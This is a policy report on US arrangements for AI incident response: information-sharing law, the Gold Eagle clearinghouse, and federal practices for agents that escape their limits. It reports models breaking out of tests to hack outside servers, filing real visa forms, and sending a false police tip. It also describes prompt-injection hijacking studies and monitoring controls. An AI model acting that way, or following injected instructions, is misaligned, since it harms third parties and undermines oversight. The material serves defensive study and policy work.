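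PyTorch's maintainers announced the problem on 30 December, told users to uninstall the test version, and renamed the component. They could do this quickly by themselves, but finding the victims was harder because anyone can download PyTorch without registering, so they had no list of who had installed the bad copy. Some of the victims worked for companies that build AI models, and the stolen information might have helped an attacker get into their employers' networks.

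Enhanced coordination could help here because no single organisation had all the information. The repository had download records, cloud providers could look for the malicious package on machines they hosted, and security companies could watch for traffic to the attacker's server. CISA could put these organisations in touch, collect their findings and send out one set of instructions. It could also tell federal agencies to check their own machines. The case shows a need for coordination, but it happened two years before the playbook, so it is not evidence that CISA's process meets that need.

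The exercise that tested the playbook's draft is still the clearest public evidence of the playbook in use. Outsiders can't easily tell how often companies have used it since, because most reports would carry markings that limit who may see them. The January 2025 text also predates Gold Eagle and the AI Action Plan, in which the White House told CISA to revise its incident-response playbooks for AI. Companies following that text therefore have to work out for themselves how the newer arrangements fit.

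### The law that protects companies that share

When a company reports an attack, a customer might use the report in a lawsuit, or a journalist might obtain it through a freedom-of-information request. Competitors who discuss an attack together might also worry about antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lawyers often call "CISA 2015", reduces these risks. The act is older than the agency with the same initials.

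According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the law allows private entities to share information about threats and defences with each other and with the government. It protects them from liability when they do so under its terms, and from antitrust liability for taking part. It also exempts the shared information from federal and state disclosure requirements. Private entities have to remove personal information before sharing.

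That last condition may take more work to meet for AI incidents than for ordinary ones. A typical threat indicator, such as the address of a malicious website, contains nothing personal, but the evidence of a prompt injection may be a chat log full of customers' names and questions, which someone has to go through first.

The law doesn't specifically mention AI. It probably protects companies that share a malicious prompt, because the prompt is a way of getting past a security measure. It is less clear whether a company could also share, for example, a general account of how its model behaved after someone poisoned the training data. The research service reports that some observers want Congress to expand the definitions when it renews the law, so that companies know what they can safely share.

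### Repeated expiry

Congress wrote the law to last ten years. It expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown, and Congress revived it in November. It expired again on 30 January 2026. Trump signed a renewal on 3 February that lasted until 30 September, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026).

Congress kept the law from lapsing in September by passing a stopgap funding bill that extended it to 11 December (DiMolfetta (2026), *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December the House introduced another stopgap, which would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the law again (Matishak (2026), *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Unless Congress enacts that bill or another extension, the law's protections end on 11 December.

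Hardly anyone seems to want this arrangement. The Trump administration has asked for a ten-year renewal. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November a coalition of 35 industry groups also pressed Congress to act, and that banks and utilities were among those asking for an extension to 2035. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, who insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul is about to give up the chair, and Matishak expects the Democrat Maggie Hassan to lead the committee next year, so a longer renewal may become easier.

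If the law expired, sharing would not become illegal in general, and the government could probably keep running its technical systems. According to the Congressional Research Service, Homeland Security was already building its automated exchange of threat indicators under other powers before 2015. The risk is that company lawyers would advise against using the exchange. Even short renewals may discourage some sharing, because a company that needs months to set up a sharing agreement can't be sure the law's protection will still exist when it finishes. Doc McConnell of the security firm Finite State called short renewals "counterproductive" in a comment published in *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026).

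The government wants companies to share more cybersecurity information. On the same day as the House bill, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026) reported that officials were worried they did not know enough about growing threats.

### Gold Eagle, the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse

AI models now find software flaws faster than people can fix them. Volunteers who maintain free software say AI-generated bug reports have overwhelmed them, and some of the reports are accurate. If ten companies scan the same popular program, its maintainers may get ten reports of one flaw while another program gets no attention.

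In section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse. Its tasks are to coordinate scanning so that organisations don't duplicate each other's work, to find and confirm flaws, and to decide which fixes are most urgent and help distribute them. The Treasury must consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA.

The administration launched the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026, 12 days after the deadline. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking reports and would use the government's existing powers and resources. A senior official told reporters that engineers from government and industry would work on the fixes together, and that closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos would help find flaws (The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*).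 Staff were still building a way to send the details to the people who needed them without leaking them.

Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix vulnerabilities. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration did not explain at launch how it would protect sensitive data or how the clearinghouse would fit with CISA's programmes. It also did not name the participating companies, although Cybersecurity Dive reported that Anthropic had said it would join.

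### How it overlaps with CISA's existing channels

Gold Eagle's intake system, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), was already CISA's main tool for coordinated disclosure, though several early reports described it as a new platform. In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw and the software's maker agree on a fix before publishing the details. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute hosts VINCE, and CISA sponsors it. VINCE accepts anonymous reports, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*.

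CISA explained how Gold Eagle and VINCE work together in a fact sheet on 14 August. Gold Eagle does the first sorting of AI-generated reports at scale and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the requirements then become cases in VINCE (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). People who find flaws in the traditional way should keep using VINCE directly. The law firm Wiley Rein adds that companies should keep reporting active incidents through existing incident channels (*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, 2026).

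| What an organisation wants to report | Where it can go | Who runs the channel |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on its AI system | The JCDC, using the playbook | CISA |
| A software flaw that an AI tool found | Gold Eagle | Treasury, CISA and the Department of War |
| A software flaw that a person found | VINCE | Carnegie Mellon, for CISA |
| Technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious web address | Automated Indicator Sharing | Homeland Security |

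One event can belong in several rows. If a utility's AI scanner found a flaw, and the utility learned from its logs that someone had already used the flaw to reach its AI system, the first, second and fourth rows would all apply. A small utility might reasonably want a single place to send everything.

Gold Eagle also competes for attention with private programmes that coordinate fixes for open-source software, which is one of its priorities. The Linux Foundation has set up Akrites, with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and the security company Chainguard runs Athena with partners including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase.

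### Will companies use it?

Security specialists were sceptical a month after the launch. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Alex Stamos, Corridor's chief security officer, argued that the private sector was already doing the job well. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, doubted that people would report to Gold Eagle first, but thought it could help with flaws that need national coordination. Both men have some interest in a limited federal role because their companies sell related services, and Lorenc's runs one of the private alternatives. Lorenc nevertheless said that telling people about flaws and how to respond was an important job for the government.

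Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said the Carnegie Mellon team that reviews the reports doesn't have enough analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Such delays would be harmful, because the security company Mandiant found in March that patches already arrived an average of seven days after attackers had a working exploit. Moussouris also warned that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract hackers. She advised limiting the programme to what its staff can handle and recording a baseline now so that people can later judge whether it helped.

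Legal risk may keep some companies from reporting flaws to Gold Eagle. A cybersecurity lawyer warned in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by doing so. The bank's supervisor might ask, for example, why it had run software with a known flaw for two months. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that there was little detail on how the government would protect companies that come forward, and that they might hesitate most when a flaw has no fix yet.

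The 2015 law should cover much of this, since it includes some protection against regulatory enforcement. But Wiley Rein advises companies to check whether their activities qualify and, if not, to look for protection in the terms of participation. The White House also treats the law as essential to the clearinghouse. The senior official who briefed reporters in July said without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

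### CISA's capacity and the planned sharing centre

Both the playbook and Gold Eagle depend on CISA, which has become weaker since it published the playbook. The agency lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. Stamos said Trump had also ended an important mechanism for working with industry and frozen many of CISA's partnerships with infrastructure operators. He wants the government to restaff the agency and rebuild those relationships before it creates anything new. Moussouris said Treasury has neither the mission to coordinate fixes nor the trust that CISA and Carnegie Mellon have built with researchers over decades. Treasury does have close ties to the large banks, which were among the first companies to use Mythos.

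The White House also left CISA out of the AI task force it set up in the autumn. Experts said in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result. The playbook's enhanced coordination needs people who already know whom to call at a power company or a hospital group. Even a company that fills in the checklist correctly can get little help if nobody at CISA has time to read it.

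The AI Action Plan requested an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), which would add another channel for sharing information. Similar centres already exist for particular industries. The finance centre, for example, passes warnings between banks, and its members pay for it. The AI centre would cover all critical infrastructure sectors, and Homeland Security would set it up with help from the National Cyber Director's office.

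Such a centre could help organisations that are outside the JCDC and may never see the warnings CISA gives its partners. It could tell a rural hospital about a new form of prompt injection, which is outside Gold Eagle's main work of getting software flaws fixed. But it would need the same legal protections as the other channels and probably many of the same specialists. Homeland Security would also have to tell companies when to report to the centre and when to report to the JCDC.

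## What should a developer do when an AI agent causes the incident?

A developer whose AI agent oversteps its limits should stop the agent, save the evidence, tell anyone the agent affected, notify the government and strengthen the controls before starting again. NIST, NSA and CISA recommended these steps on 16 October 2026 in their joint document on training and testing advanced agents. All ten practices in the document are voluntary, including notifying the government.

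The agencies wrote the document after a summer of incidents during AI testing. According to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said that their models had left test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. Many of the companies' researchers thought it possible that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes had happened that summer. Such uncertainty suggests that the companies were not monitoring their tests very closely.

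Some of the incidents involved no hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Instead, it used the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

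### Control incidents and near-misses

The agencies call this kind of event a control incident. An agent causes one when, without instruction, it takes significant actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator set to define the task or keep people in charge. The event counts whether it happens in development, testing or ordinary use, even if it affects no one outside the company.

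"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. In the earlier example of the bank's document assistant, the hidden text in the PDF is an attacker's instruction, so the agencies would not treat a resulting leak as primarily a control incident. The same applies to incidents caused by a deliberately backdoored model.

A near-miss is an event that created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident but did not become one. It would probably be a near-miss if an agent repeatedly tried to reach an outside server and only a firewall stopped it. Near-misses show which safeguards are close to failing, and they do much less harm than accidents.

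The word "significant" is a weak point in the definition. The Australian booking assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list did something its user had not approved, but two developers could reasonably disagree about whether to report it. The NSA (2026) added some confusion in a press release four days later by describing control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that switched off its own monitoring inside a sealed test might not count under that wording, but it could under the document's definition, which developers should follow.

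The threshold is still far lower than in earlier work on loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), used that term for failures of human oversight with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Twenty unfinished visa forms are far less serious, but a developer can learn from them without waiting for a catastrophe.

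### When one event is both kinds of incident

The same event can be both a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or the information on it is the target, and a control incident, in which the AI system is the source.

In the clearest example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test in July. This was a control incident for OpenAI, because its agents were the source, and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face, which had to respond as it would to any other break-in.

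| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes a bank's assistant disclose records | No, because an attacker instructed it | Yes |
| A model under test files visa applications on a live website | Yes | Not in the usual sense, since nobody compromised the website |
| A model under test breaks into another company's servers | Yes | Yes |

The agencies also give examples outside computer security, such as an agent that moves physical machinery or makes a payment without permission.

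The legal definition of a cybersecurity incident blurs the line between cybersecurity incidents and control incidents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from the 2014 information security act. CISA's playbook for attacks on AI has a definition much like the first half of this one but leaves out the second half, which covers violations of "security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies". An agent that ignores its operator's security rules arguably violates a security policy even if it never acts outside the operator's own systems. Under a literal reading, many control incidents are therefore also cybersecurity incidents, and a company whose contract requires it to report cybersecurity incidents should check the contract's wording.

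A developer may not know at first what kind of incident it has. For example, an agent that sends files to a stranger could be following an injected instruction or acting without one. The two cases look the same until someone reads the logs, so it is safer to collect evidence for both and classify the incident later.

### The ten practices

The agencies wrote these practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards are a particular concern. That description fits both the companies and CAISI, which tests some models with their safeguards switched off. The practices may also apply to businesses that deploy such agents.

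| Stage | Practice | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Limit what an agent can reach, and be able to stop it |
| Prepare | 2. Staff and organisational readiness | Settle who does what before anything happens |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Notice a problem while it is still small |
| Detect | 4. Validating and securing the monitors | Make sure that the monitoring works and is hard to tamper with |
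| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence | Find out what the agent did and why |
| Respond | 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Limit the damage |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment | Prevent a repeat when the agent restarts |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties | Let them protect themselves |
| Report | 9. Notifying the government | Let agencies compare cases and warn others |
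| Report | 10. Sharing information publicly | Let other developers and researchers learn |

Much of the first practice, **preparation**, is ordinary security, such as least privilege and a monitored gateway that lets an agent reach only a short list of approved addresses. For agents specifically, developers should also use single-use infrastructure, restrict communication between agents to intended channels, tell each agent plainly what is out of bounds, and pay special attention to any route by which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unobserved.

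The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup. Companies should therefore take small errors more seriously, because a capable agent could start by exploiting a misconfigured server that a human tester might overlook for a year.

Developers should also use both people and AI systems to test their controls before relying on them. The agencies would limit AI red-teaming to cases where straying out of scope could not harm critical systems, and leave how to red-team for those systems to future work. This is awkward for anyone preparing an agent for a power company, where thorough testing matters most.

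Under the second practice, developers run drills, set criteria for what counts as an incident and give outsiders a way to report one. They should also have a system for scoring severity, but the agencies list severity scores as future work too. Until there is a common scale, each company has to invent its own, and two companies may rate the same incident differently. The lack of a common scale also affects the rest of the document, because the agencies say some practices may apply only above a certain severity.

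**Detection.** Johnson reports that the agencies recommend outside monitoring tools and warn against relying only on AI systems to watch and restrain other AI systems. But Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI for this work because tests produce too much data for people to read. People could still check a sample of what the monitors pass as harmless, and hard limits on network access work even if no one reads the data.

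According to Hoefer, the measures that the agencies recommend include tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did and a root-cause analysis. Shutting down a machine to stop an agent can erase evidence in its memory, so a developer needs to plan for both stopping the agent and saving the evidence. Johnson says that the company should write shutdown policies in advance, and that its executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project once they know the risks. An engineer with a deadline probably shouldn't decide alone that a test is safe to resume.

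### Whom to tell, and when

Affected parties need information most urgently. A company whose servers an agent has entered needs to know when it happened, which accounts and addresses the agent used, what it copied or changed, and whether it left anything behind. The developer can send most of this before it understands why the agent did it. If the developer waited for the root-cause analysis, the company would meanwhile be mistakenly looking for a human attacker or not investigating at all.

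Developers can report control incidents and near-misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA through channels the agencies provide. They can learn little from a single odd event, but Hoefer argues that a collection of reports could show over time which failures recur, which safeguards catch them and which alarming behaviours seldom lead to harm.

The White House has begun a second reporting arrangement. In early October its task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and similar events. The task force is interested in a wider range of incidents, including jailbreaks, than the three agencies, which concentrate on agents that overstep without being told to. Both would be interested in the Hugging Face break-in, so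 a developer in OpenAI's position would probably have to report it twice.

A developer can report an incident promptly only if it detects the incident promptly. In July, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the incident, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic detected it. A rule requiring companies to report within three days of discovery would have shortened the delay by a week or so at most, while better monitoring could have shortened it by two months.

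A deadline that runs from discovery also favors companies that monitor carelessly, because they discover less and therefore have less to report. Asking developers to give three dates (when the event happened, when they found it and when they told the victim) would at least make slow detection visible.

### What to publish

The case for publishing an account of the incident is that most of the people who could prevent the next one work for other organizations. Hoefer points out that evaluators could test for behaviour that has occurred, standards bodies could see which precautions work, and insurers could judge which controls reduce risk. A useful public account would include the agent's task, what it did instead, the control that failed, the three dates and the fix. A developer can leave out details that would help someone repeat the event, and should ask victims before naming them.

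A frank incident report creates legal risk for the developer, because the details that most help other engineers, such as what failed and who knew about it, are also the most useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. The protections of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act may not cover a report about an agent that filed forms on the wrong website, because no attack was involved. Company lawyers may therefore prefer short reports, or none. Hoefer cites recent work by the think tank GovAI, which recommends extending reporting schemes to near-misses and finding ways to encourage early, frank reports.

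### The general guide to incident response

The most relevant NIST guidance for the victim of a break-in by an agent is still SP 800-61 revision 3, the April 2025 guide by Nelson and colleagues. It covers cybersecurity incidents at organisations of every kind and is voluntary for private ones. The previous revision, from 2012, described incident response as a cycle that a separate team went through occasionally, when incidents were relatively rare and usually over in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so revision 3 treats response as part of everyday risk management and organises it by the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework.

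SP 800-61 dropped most of its instructions on how to carry out a response, because techniques change too fast for a fixed document. The October practices restore some of that detail for one narrow case. They also make reporting a separate stage, whereas SP 800-61 treats it as part of detecting, responding and recovering.

NIST plans to update SP 800-61 for AI, though the scope is unsettled. At a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, described three roles AI can play in an incident: a target, a deceiver (such as one that writes better phishing emails) and a force multiplier that runs a whole campaign. In the last two roles the AI works for an attacker or a defender, but an agent in a control incident works for neither, which helps explain why the agencies needed a new term by October.

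### Developers, deployers and users

The NIST organisers of the May workshop proposed two categories of AI incident. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) calls them AI cybersecurity incidents, in which the AI is under attack, and AI-induced incidents, in which the AI's development, use or malfunction causes harm. AI-induced incidents range from an AI helping with a bioweapon to a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions. Some control incidents are also AI-induced incidents, but a control incident does not need to cause harm. NIST planned to work on the two categories separately and to limit its work on AI-induced incidents mainly to national security and public safety.

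NIST published its workshop report, IR 8621, on 2 November. The report covers gaps in preparedness and the roles of the organisations involved, and lists clarifying the duties of developers, deployers and users as future work.

Suppose a hospital rents a scheduling agent from a software firm, which built it on another company's model. The agent emails patient details to the wrong clinic, and the nurse who gave it the task sees the result first. The hospital knows what access the agent had, the software firm has the record of its actions, and only the model's developer can tell whether the same thing has happened to other customers. Each of these three organizations could reasonably expect another to report the incident. The October practices help less here than in a laboratory, where one company usually holds all the evidence. For now, the hospital's best protection is a contract that states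 who keeps the logs, who can stop the agent and who notifies whom.

### No duty to report

Two days before the agencies published their practices, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing mandatory, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. The agencies recommended that developers work with independent auditors but left the choice to the companies. Critics already complain that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a few small research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they don't hire established incident-response firms. This criticism has some merit when the task is investigating a break-in, but less when it is working out why a model acted as it did, which is a newer skill.

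In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the document leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies tell developers to coordinate with affected parties and accept their reports, but the guidance is voluntary, so victims can't make developers do either. A victim may also never learn that an intrusion in its logs came from someone's test.

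The White House task force's demand for immediate disclosure would need a statute behind it to bind private companies. The 2022 law on critical infrastructure does not fill that gap yet. Poireault (2026) reported in late September that key details of its reporting rules were still uncertain. Those rules are aimed at infrastructure operators, so a hospital might have to report an agent's break-in while the agent's developer would not have to.

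Developers have accepted parts of the case for stricter rules. On 28 September, before the federal document appeared, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The paper also includes guidelines for investigating incidents. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI agrees that risks now arise earlier, during development itself, but says it is not seeking to mandate requirements.

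Voluntary reporting can work tolerably well while companies want to show good faith, as Anthropic did with the visa forms. It works worst for serious incidents that no outsider has noticed, because companies then have the strongest reasons to stay quiet. The totals are also hard to interpret. A developer that reports thirty control incidents may have more dangerous agents than one that reports two, or it may just have better monitors.

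## How do testing standards and operational playbooks connect?

Testing standards and operational playbooks share some numbering, some vocabulary and a few citations, but no federal document makes anyone responsible for passing results between them. Operators need test results to know which failures to expect and how hard they would be for an attacker to cause, and testers need incident reports to learn which attacks people really use and which their tests missed.

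Many operators are not ready to use such results. Robert Saul, who manages Amazon Web Services' incident-response team for customers, wrote in the abstract for his talk at NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents that organisations deploy AI faster than they update their response plans (NIST, 2026). He added that every phase of a response needs rethinking when the target is a model or an agent. He also described SP 800-61, NIST's incident guide, by the four phases of its 2012 edition, which NIST had replaced a year before the workshop.

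### The agent-hijacking study of January 2025

An early government study shows what operators can learn from a test and how easily they could misread the results. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the study's experiments on hijacking agents through indirect prompt injection, which CAISI's predecessor published in January 2025.

The testers used AgentDojo, a public test suite from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates four settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent encounters an attack while doing a legitimate task for its user. If it completes the attacker's task, it counts as hijacked. The testers fixed bugs in the suite and added tests for three more kinds of harm: running an attacker's program, sending out large amounts of user data and sending personalised phishing emails.

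The agent ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024 and then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. A red team from the American and British institutes then used some of the workspace tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tested them on workspace tasks it had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

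In a separate measurement, the team tested five malicious tasks and found an average attack success rate of 57% with one try and 80% with 25 tries. If every attack had a 57% chance on each try, nearly all would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries. About a fifth never did, so the agent resisted some attacks consistently and others only by luck.

The average also obscured large differences between the five tasks. The agent often ran a malicious script, which can enable many other attacks. It was much less likely to complete a long sequence of stealing files, deleting them and demanding a ransom, but one success there could be disastrous. An operator could use these separate results, but not the 57% average alone, to choose safeguards such as removing the agent's ability to run downloaded programs.

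A test result therefore applies only to the kind of attacker the test simulated. The 11% figure applies to attackers who reuse published attacks, and the 81% figure applies to those who have studied the model. An operator who planned around 11% would have treated hijacking as fairly rare.

### What newer tests show

Public competitions have since brought in far more attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson, 2025) reported on one with 22 agents and 44 realistic scenarios. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 of them, about one in thirty, made an agent break its operator's policies, for instance by opening data it should not have accessed. The rate depends on the participants' skill as well as on the agents, but one in thirty is still a serious risk if an attacker can send hundreds of emails for free.

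About a year after the hijacking study, CAISI helped analyse a second competition, hosted by the security company Gray Swan. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 frontier models, and every model failed at least once. Because there were roughly 19,000 attempts per model, the differences in how often models failed are more informative than the fact that they all did. Some failed far more often than others, and the more capable models were not always safer.

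Attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A test suite built from attacks on weak models will therefore make strong models look safer than they are. Attacks tailored to each model, like those CAISI later used on GLM-5.2, reduce this problem.

### The links on paper

A crosswalk is a table that matches the items in one framework with those in another. In 2023, NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a crosswalk between the AI Risk Management Framework and AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. The crosswalk helps a company that wants to satisfy both governments, but it does not turn a test result into an incident procedure.

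For incidents, the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) serves much of the purpose of a crosswalk. The current SP 800-61 is a CSF profile (NIST, 2025), and so is the draft Cyber AI Profile. A security team can therefore look up an outcome such as PR.AA-05, on access permissions, in both documents and compare the advice.

In their October 2026 practices for AI agents, NIST, NSA and CISA assign the same Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) item, ID.IM-02, to both red-teaming an agent's controls and running incident drills. ID.IM-02 covers improvements that an organisation identifies through tests and exercises, and its use for both is probably the closest formal connection between testing and operations. The agencies assign no CSF item to their advice to tell agents what is out of bounds, perhaps because ordinary software does not take instructions in English.

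**Shared attack names** are a second link. The JCDC playbook takes its names for attacks on AI from ATLAS. On 9 November 2026 CISA released a new incident form that uses ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attackers' techniques. Consistent terms make it easier for CISA to compare reports and notice that two attacks belong to one campaign (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). The form's broad categories are malicious software, deception of people, hacking and insider threats. Prompt injection fits none of these well, because the attacker deceives a model, not a person.

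Citations are the third connection. In January 2026, NIST asked the public how to secure agents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) cited CAISI's research on hijacking alongside operational safeguards such as least privilege. At the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon used the JCDC playbook's definition of an AI cybersecurity incident as NIST's working definition and listed prompt injection among the examples.

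### What is missing

No published federal document names a test score at which an operator must add a particular safeguard. NIST AI 800-2 covers how to measure and report a score, and SP 800-53 lists safeguards, but neither specifies what an agency should do if its assistant fails 15% of hijacking tests. The secret threshold under Executive Order 14409 is the closest equivalent, but crossing it leads to a designation rather than a required safeguard.

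The documents also define an incident differently. In its first tabletop exercise, CISA counted only events that were "significant enough to cause disruption to the system's behavior" and needed intervention, according to SecurityWeek. The later playbook has no such condition. The table applies four definitions to an assistant that encounters a hidden instruction.

| Definition | The system blocks the instruction | The assistant leaks a file but otherwise works normally |
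|---|---|---|
| CISA's first exercise (2024) | No incident | Only if the leak counts as a disruption |
| JCDC playbook (2025) | Probably an incident | Incident |
| SP 800-61 (2025) | Probably an incident | Incident |
| Control incident (October 2026) | No | No, because an attacker gave the instruction |

Anyone who adds up incidents from several sources will be counting different things, and blocked attacks are the most likely to be left out. Testers would want those attacks included because they show what people are trying.

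Benchmark designers also have no set way to get incident data. CISA (2025) presented the playbook as a way to make AI systems more resilient, but reports made under it lead mainly to warnings and fixes, not to new tests. CAISI receives attack data from the Gray Swan competition and plans to use it in its own tests. It can also receive reports of control incidents, but that category excludes prompt injection, so CAISI may learn more about hijacking from competitions than from real victims. In November, NIST listed sharing incident information as future work.

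Even a good incident report may not contain what a tester needs. CISA needs the technique and some technical signs of the attack so it can warn other victims. To rebuild the attack as a test, CAISI would also need its exact wording, the model version, the tools the agent could use and the number of earlier failed attempts.

### One weakness from start to finish

Suppose a federal benefits agency gives its caseworkers an assistant that reads incoming email, looks up the sender's case and drafts a reply. Any email may contain hidden instructions. If the agency gets the model through USAi, the government's shared AI platform, CAISI may already have evaluated it under the purchasing agreement NIST announced. That evaluation would not cover the mailbox and case files the agency connects to the model.

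The agency starts its testing with the extended version of AgentDojo, which is available in a public library of tests, as Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* explains. The suite measures both how well an agent does its job and how well it resists attack, so an assistant can't pass by refusing to work. The agency adds 200 scenarios based on its own email. The assistant fails 8 of them (4%) when testers try each one once and 30 (15%) when they try each one 25 times. Sending repeated emails costs an attacker almost nothing, so 15% is the better guide to the risk.

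A senior official must decide whether 15% is acceptable without a federal threshold to compare it with. The agency applies the least-privilege control (AC-06) from SP 800-53, so the assistant can open only the sender's case and can draft a reply but not send it. When the testers repeat the 200 scenarios, no attack succeeds.

Four months later, someone imitates a claimant's email address and sends a message containing a hidden instruction. The assistant puts the claimant's bank details in the draft, and a busy caseworker sends it. The access rule worked as designed, because the details came from the right case. The test did not cover this danger because it counted a hijack only when the assistant completed the attacker's task by itself, not when it wrote a bad draft that a person might send.

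The agency follows SP 800-61 and reports the leak to CISA. It is required to report, but *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that reporting is still voluntary for other organisations. CISA estimates in its paperwork notice that the form takes 30 minutes, including the time to gather information. The agency can add the ATLAS number for prompt injection so that CISA's analysts don't file the case as ordinary phishing.

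The agency should now score what the assistant writes in drafts and include caseworkers in some of the trials. It should also write many variations of the attack and keep some of them from the engineers who fix the assistant. Otherwise the engineers could block one sentence, pass the test and leave the weakness in place. Other agencies would benefit from the same test, but nobody is required to write it up for them or send it to CAISI.

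| Step | Document that governs it | Status for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Run and report the test | NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft |
| Decide whether the failure rate is acceptable | None sets a rate | Left to a senior official |
| Choose safeguards | SP 800-53 | Required |
| Adapt them to an agent | Control overlay for single agents | Not yet drafted |
| Respond to the leak | SP 800-61 | Applies to federal agencies |
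| Report the leak | CISA's reporting rules | Required |
| Describe the attack on the AI | JCDC playbook | Voluntary |
| Turn the incident into a shared test | None | Left to goodwill |

### One scheme or separate owners?

The gaps in the table are a reason to merge testing and operations into one scheme. A single owner could use one definition of an incident, tie safeguards to test results and require a new test after each serious failure. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, has combined the two on a small scale. Its work includes an analysis of 169 AI incidents, red-teaming of three systems and a 60-minute exercise in which participants respond to a fictional AI failure. NIST already has a role in both testing and operations, because the AI Action Plan made it responsible for including AI in the standards and equipment of incident-response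 teams.

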